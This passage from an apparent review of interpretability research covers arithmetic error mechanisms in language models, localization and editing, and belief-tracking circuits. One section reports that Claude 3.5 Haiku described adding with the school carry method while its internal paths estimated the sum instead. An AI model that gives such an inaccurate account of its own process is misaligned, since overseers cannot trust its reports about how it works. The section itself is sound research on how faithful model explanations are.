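
Wen and colleagues used two probes to help locate the fault. One estimated the sum of the digits in the current column from the model's final state, and the other estimated the carry from the same state. Combining the first probe's estimate with the true carry gave 96 per cent of digits correctly, while combining the true column sum with the second probe's estimate gave only 90.5 per cent. The state therefore contains better information about the column sum than about the carry.

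They also used steering. For columns in which the digits add up to a number ending in 3, they calculated the direction from the average state for a carry of 1, where the model writes 4, to the average state for a carry of 2, where it writes 5. They then measured how far they had to move four individual states before the answer changed:

| Carry potential | Model's digit | Correct digit | Shift needed |
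|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 1.96 | 5 | 4 | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 4 | 5 | +0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |

The two wrong answers took less steering to change, as the account predicts. But this result comes from the final layer, where the state already determines the next digit. Almost any account would predict that moving a state from typical 4s towards typical 5s changes the answer to 5, and that states near the boundary need the least steering. A stronger test would alter the estimate of the carry in an earlier layer and check whether the model rounds it as the formula predicts.

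One-column lookahead, a rival account, also predicts errors near whole numbers, so comparing the error curve with a flat line does not rule it out. Bie and colleagues' close carries cannot separate the two accounts either, because their column sums include any incoming carry. A sum of 9 or 10 therefore means that the carry potential lies between 0.9 and 1.1, where both accounts predict errors.

Some problems do separate them. These are the predicted error rates for the first digit, taking σ = 0.05 for illustration:

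| Problem | Carry potential | One-column lookahead | Noisy carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 + 150 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 256 + 142 | 0.98 | 50% | 34% |
| 246 + 155 | 1.01 | 50% | 42% |
| 270 + 130 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% |

Both accounts predict trouble on the middle two problems, which come from Baeumel and colleagues, as they do on 72 − 37 in the subtraction test. The first and last problems would be more informative because the accounts' predictions differ. In 240 + 150, the tens digits add up to 9, so a model that looks only one column ahead has to guess whether to carry, but the potential is far enough from 1 to avoid trouble. In 270 + 130, the tens digits add up to 10, so looking one column ahead is enough, but the potential is at the boundary.

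### From addition to multiplication

Wen and colleagues describe rounding a continuous carry potential as a universal part of how language models do arithmetic. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested whether the same account explains errors in multiplication, since long multiplication also involves adding columns and carrying. They gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit.

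On products of two-digit numbers, Qwen3.5-2B's errors did not form bathtubs. The best-fitting curve had σ = 0.13 and R² = −1.74. Since

R² = 1 − (squared error of the curve / squared error of the flat line)

the curve's squared error was 2.74 times that of a flat line. Carrying still seemed to matter, because accuracy generally fell as problems required more carries.

One possible explanation for the failure is that carry potentials can be far larger in multiplication than in addition. In 99 × 99, the tens column adds up to 81 + 81 = 162 and the units product is 81, so the potential into the hundreds column is 16.2 + 0.81 = 17.01. If noise grows with the potential, it could blur the pattern completely. Another possible explanation is that the model doesn't use the multiplication method taught in school, which the calculation assumes. It might still round a noisy quantity, but a different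 one.

Wen and colleagues plotted only off-by-one errors, while Bolton and colleagues plotted the overall rate of wrong digits. Bolton and colleagues also used different models and did not report testing them on addition. The poor fit could therefore be due to the change of model or measure as well as the change of task. Testing one model on both tasks and scoring them the same way would help separate these explanations.

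### Errors that keep a digit odd or even

Bolton and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen3.5-2B's errors. Of the 3,542 wrong digits the model wrote in the tens column, 92.7 per cent had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even). Choosing wrong digits at random would give 44.4 per cent, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one.

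| Model | Wrong tens digits with the correct parity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The effect was weaker in the other two Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma. Tokenization alone cannot explain the difference, because Gemma, like Qwen, has a separate token for each digit. However, Llama and Gemma were much less accurate, and if they were often close to guessing, the effect might not have shown up.

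In Qwen3.5-2B, the pattern also depended on the column. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, 64 and 85 per cent of wrong digits, respectively, were off by one, and few had the correct parity. Only the largest products have these columns, so there is less data for them. The errors resemble carry errors in addition, and a noisy carry might still explain some of the errors in large products.

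Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit. This would fit the circle with *T* = 2 that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models. But Bolton and colleagues did not measure internal states, and mistakes in the multiplication table could produce a similar pattern. If a model answers 4 × 7 with 32, the product of 4 × 8, its error is a multiple of 4, which leaves parity unchanged. Problems with only odd digits could help distinguish the two explanations, because answering 7 × 7 with 56, the product of 7 × 8, changes the parity. The pattern should therefore weaken on such problems if it comes from mistakes in the table, but not if the model tracks parity separately.

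### How far a mechanism claim extends

The noisy-carry account of addition still fits the errors of the three models in which Wen and colleagues tested it, but the results for multiplication count against treating it as a general account of arithmetic in language models. Each change of model, operation or number format adds an assumption that researchers have to test, even when the new task seems to include the old one as a step.

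Similar accuracy is a poor guide to whether a claim about one model's errors will hold for another. Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B belong to the same family and scored within 5 points of each other, but their wrong digits had the correct parity at very different rates.

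## Where kinds of evidence conflict, and proposed rules for combining them

Researchers often check a claim about where a model stores a fact by trying to change the fact there. If editing one feed-forward layer makes the model place the Space Needle in another city, it seems likely that the original fact was stored in that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters.

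### Finding a fact and changing it

They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", which in one example lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers at one token and measures how much of the probability returns:

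tracing effect = (probability after restoring − noised probability) / (original probability − noised probability)

If restoring those outputs raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

Hase and colleagues changed the facts with ROME, which alters the weights of a single feed-forward layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of that answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

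The size of the tracing effect did little to predict how well ROME's edits to GPT-J succeeded, although larger effects should go with more successful edits if edits work best where facts are stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

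Tracing was a poor guide partly because the scores varied little. The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. But tracing was also a poor guide with other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where it explained at most an additional 3.2 per cent of the variance. It helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer to a noised prompt, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

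The high scores also suggest why the two measures disagree. A transformer builds up information over many layers, and a strong enough edit at one layer can apparently override what the others contribute. Tracing measures whether a state carries information about the fact, while editing measures whether a change at some point can produce a different answer. A successful edit at one layer therefore does not show that the model's original answer came from that layer.

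### Successful edits in arbitrary places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, constructed a case in which editing seemed to confirm a location but turned out to be no evidence for it. They trained a probe on each of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Steering these heads made the model's answers more truthful without making them less informative. Steering 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect, so the result passed the standard control.

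The steering vectors, however, came from the same internal states as the probes. A head with an inaccurate probe would tend to get a poor steering vector, so the control varied the quality of the vectors as well as the choice of heads. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the selected set, and about as well as an edit to all the heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, 5 also did as well, and none of the 5 had an accurate probe.

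These figures limit the likelihood ratio. Suppose a head responsible for truthfulness would always pass the editing test. A random head passes about 5 times in 24, so a successful edit at one head multiplies the odds that the head is responsible by at most 24 / 5 = 4.8. For sets of 16 heads, the ratio is close to 1.

Patching a state from one ordinary prompt into another is less vulnerable to this problem because the experimenter inserts only what the model produced. A trained edit is far less constrained and can add something the model never does on its own.

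### A model's account of its own method

Language models can also describe how they reached an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared such a description with the internal steps that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* explains their method, which replaces the model's feed-forward layers with a more interpretable component and then follows how each step contributes to the answer.

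The researchers found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these give 95. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn at school.

The substitute component only approximates the original layers, so the paths need to be checked by intervening in the model itself. Errors could also help distinguish carrying from estimating. A forgotten carry turns 95 into 85, whereas a poor estimate could be 85 or 105, since estimates can miss in either direction, as GPT-J's answers do.

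The model's explanation is much weaker evidence than either of these. Its training text contains many descriptions of the school method, so it would probably describe that method however it added. The description may be accurate for a different network. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) mentions a small transformer for five-digit addition that failed on sums such as 77,778 + 22,222, where a carry has to pass through four digits. One would expect this kind of error from a digit-by-digit procedure.

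People also give plausible but wrong accounts of what they did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions and changed their minds as a result. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

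Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it. These explanations are right when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible, so even a correct explanation does not show that the person observed the mental process behind the behaviour.

The stocking study remains in dispute. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that those who cite it against introspection are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to report. The shoppers might, for example, have accurately reported what they noticed about the fabric, while the effect of position appeared only in the totals across all shoppers. A later experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, reported in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), avoids this difficulty. They asked people to choose between photographs of faces and sometimes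 secretly swapped the photographs afterwards. Many people did not notice and explained a choice they had not made. Their explanations differed very little from those for real choices.

A similar manipulation could test models' explanations. Researchers could disable the path that estimates the sum. If the model then added in another way, an accurate explanation should change too. An unchanged explanation would not be evidence of how the model adds. Unlike an explanation given afterward, reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer, but Shah and colleagues point out that it may still omit the real source of a decision.

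### False beliefs and transparent bags

Psychologists use false-belief tests to find out whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In one story, Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green cupboard while Maxi is away. A child who understands Maxi's belief will say that he thinks the chocolate is still in the blue cupboard.

Keller and Eisenmann describe how Michal Kosinski tested models on 40 tasks of this kind, newly written so that the models could not rely on memorised stories. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then showed that small changes to such stories could make a model fail. In a standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that the person could now see the popcorn. *Agentic Large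 Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models match people on many tests of this kind but still fail after simple changes to the format.

Ullman's result could mean that the model had learned the usual ending of the story and did not track what the person believed. It could also mean that the model tracked beliefs but did not infer that people can see through a transparent bag. Keller and Eisenmann cite research that traces many errors to poor knowledge of the physical world, but both explanations predict the same wrong answer.

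### How a model retrieves a character's belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked for the mechanism behind correct answers. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, they found these steps:

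1. The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. It adds the marks for Carla and the cup to its state at the word "coffee".
3. At the end of the question, it uses the same marks to find the matching drink. The result is a pointer to "the second drink", not yet the word itself.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, it follows the pointer and retrieves "coffee".

The best evidence for the pointer comes from the kind of patch that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used on lists of names and foods. Prakash and colleagues copied the state from the end of a prompt whose answer was "tea", the first drink in its story, into the run whose correct answer was "coffee". In layers 34 to 52, the patch changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the receiving story, so the state carried the drink's position. From about layer 56, the same patch changed the answer to "tea".

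Some stories also said whether one character could observe the other. In those stories, the model used a further lookup to connect an observer with what the other character had done. Changing the model's internal state in layers 10 to 23 at the sentence about visibility was enough to make it treat an unaware character as aware.

Prakash and colleagues did not test this mechanism on stories like Ullman's. They ran the patching experiments on 80 samples that the model answered correctly, so the results describe only its successes. The containers were opaque, the stories stated who could see what, and the instructions explained that characters know only what they do or observe. The researchers also found preliminary evidence of the same mechanism on a benchmark with more varied stories, but they could not repeat every experiment there. The two findings are compatible, because a model could retrieve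 beliefs in this way and still fail to infer from the word "transparent" that someone can see the popcorn.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, designed their stories to rule out two shortcuts: repeating the last colour mentioned and copying the only colour available. In one type of story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Swapping which painter Carol saw changed the answer about her belief in about 99 per cent of cases.

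They also gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found two sets of directions at the end of the question, one that selects the believed colour and one that selects the real colour. Removing the belief directions from OLMo-2-7B cut its score on belief questions from 96 per cent to zero, and removing the reality directions cut its score on reality questions from 100 to 2 per cent. Control removals had almost no effect.

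Before testing Mistral and OLMo-2, Steele and colleagues decided that the results would count as a dissociation if neither set of directions had more than 30 per cent of the other's effect on the other's questions. The actual figures were 1 per cent or less. This is a stronger test than choosing a threshold after seeing the results. But these stories also say outright what each character sees. The researchers have not located the components that compute a character's belief from what the character can see, and the transparent bag is still untested.

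### Proposed rules

All three conflicts arise from treating different measurements as evidence about the same question. Similarly, overlap and cross-task faithfulness led to different conclusions about formal and functional language. Several researchers have proposed rules for avoiding this confusion.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, say every claim about a mechanism should connect four levels. They add one to Marr's three, a level of basic operations between the algorithm and the network's parts. To recall the capital of France, for example, the algorithm might promote everything associated with France, promote everything associated with capitals, and choose the word with the most support. The basic operation might be a lookup that detects a pattern and returns associated information, and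 feed-forward layers might carry it out.

They suggest that the editing result surprised people because researchers had found layers that mattered without specifying what those layers did. A step-by-step account might have described the layers' role more accurately and led to interventions that worked as predicted, but this is conjecture. If many layers can override one another, even a complete account would not identify one best place to edit, though it should predict that edits will work in many places.

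Vilas and colleagues also ask for severe tests, meaning tests that a false claim would probably fail. In terms of the likelihood ratio, passing a severe test is improbable under the rival accounts. Editing attention heads to make a model truthful was not a severe test, because editing randomly chosen heads passed too. One way to check a method's severity is to try it on a system known to lack the mechanism and see whether the result is negative.

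Hu and colleagues divide the work of establishing a mechanism into separate questions. Is a neuron, a circuit or some larger pattern the right unit to study? Does the model use the information found there? What does the unit do with that information? How do the units depend on one another, and what stays the same when conditions change? Researchers need not answer these questions in order, and every answer depends partly on how they measured it.

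Steele and colleagues' results show why it matters whether the model uses the information a probe detects. At the colour word, a probe perfectly distinguished colours that belonged to a belief from colours that belonged to reality. But the directions that carried the colour at that word affected answers to belief and reality questions alike. Someone who relied on the probe would have placed the separation between belief and reality in the wrong part of the computation.

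Hu and colleagues illustrate dependence between parts with an experiment on mice preparing a movement during a delay. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the delay ended. Each side could apparently restore the other, which no experiment on one side alone could have shown. Similarly, experiments on one layer of a model alone could not show whether several layers can each supply the same fact.

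A mechanism found in one model may not exist in others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which mechanisms in different models might correspond. They could do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other parts of the model in the same way, or have a similar geometry in the model's weights or activity.

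Trott compared attention heads that attend to the previous token across four sizes of Pythia model. Each size had nine training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the model varied more. A claim about when such heads develop would therefore generalise better than a claim about which layer contains them. Trott measured only attention, so the study does not show that the heads have the same function in every model.

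These proposals tell researchers what to establish, but they do not assign weights to results that disagree. That still requires likelihood ratios.

### A test plan for one claim

To apply these rules to the transparent bag, suppose Llama-3-70B-Instruct is given a story in which Sam finds a transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and it wrongly answers that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate. The claim to test is that the model's belief-tracking mechanism works but lacks the information that Sam can see into the bag.

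At least two rival explanations are possible. The model may recognise a familiar plot and give the usual answer regardless of what Sam can see. Or the mechanism may correctly select "popcorn" before later layers override it in favour of "chocolate".

Three experiments could separate these accounts:

- **State the missing fact.** Add "Sam can see what is inside" to the story.
- **Read the pointer.** Copy the state at the end of the failed prompt, from about layer 45, into a story about a bag of rice with the label "sugar". The two stories should mention the contents and the label in the same order.
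- **Supply visibility internally.** Put a neutral sentence in the popcorn story where the rice story says that Sam can see what is inside. Then copy the state for that sentence, from about layer 20, from the rice story into the popcorn story.

The accounts predict these answers:

| Explanation of the error | Fact stated | Pointer copied into the rice story | Visibility copied into the popcorn story |
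|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Popcorn | Sugar | Popcorn |
| Familiar plot | Chocolate | Sugar | Chocolate |
| Later override | Chocolate | Rice | Chocolate |

Using different foods in the two stories lets researchers tell whether the patch has carried over an answer or information about what Sam can see. If copying visibility produces "rice", the patch has carried over an answer. The pointer test needs two versions of the rice story, one that normally produces "rice" and one that normally produces "sugar", so that researchers don't mistake an unchanged answer for an effect.

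Before examining errors, the researchers should check that the patches work on bag stories that the model answers correctly. If they don't, the mechanism that Prakash and colleagues found may not extend to these stories, and the claim's first assumption fails. A second control is to copy the same sentence state from a story in which Sam cannot see inside the bag. This should not correct the answer. A third is to train a copy of the model to always answer with the label. The visibility patch should fail in that copy because its answer no longer depends on what Sam can see.

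The researchers should choose the layers using one set of stories and run the final test on another, with varied wording and other obstacles to sight, such as blindfolds and closed doors. They should fix the thresholds in advance. For example, they might accept the claim for now if the visibility patch corrects at least 60 per cent of the errors and the control patch corrects at most 10 per cent. They might reject it if the visibility patch works on the stories the model gets right but corrects fewer than 20 per cent of the errors. A result in between would suggest that the errors have more than one cause. With 200 independent errors, the standard error would be at most 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell these outcomes apart.

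If the researchers asked the model whether Sam can see the popcorn, the answer "no" would fit the claim. But the model may answer that question using a different process from the one being tested, as apparently happened when a model explained how it added 36 and 59. The researchers could report the answer without counting it towards the thresholds.

If the claim passes this test, the next step is to repeat the test in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where Prakash and colleagues also studied the mechanism. The layer numbers will differ, so the prediction should be that the same steps occur in the same order. If the claim fails, the evidence about Bob and Carla is still valid, but it would not explain what the model does when it must infer what a character can see.
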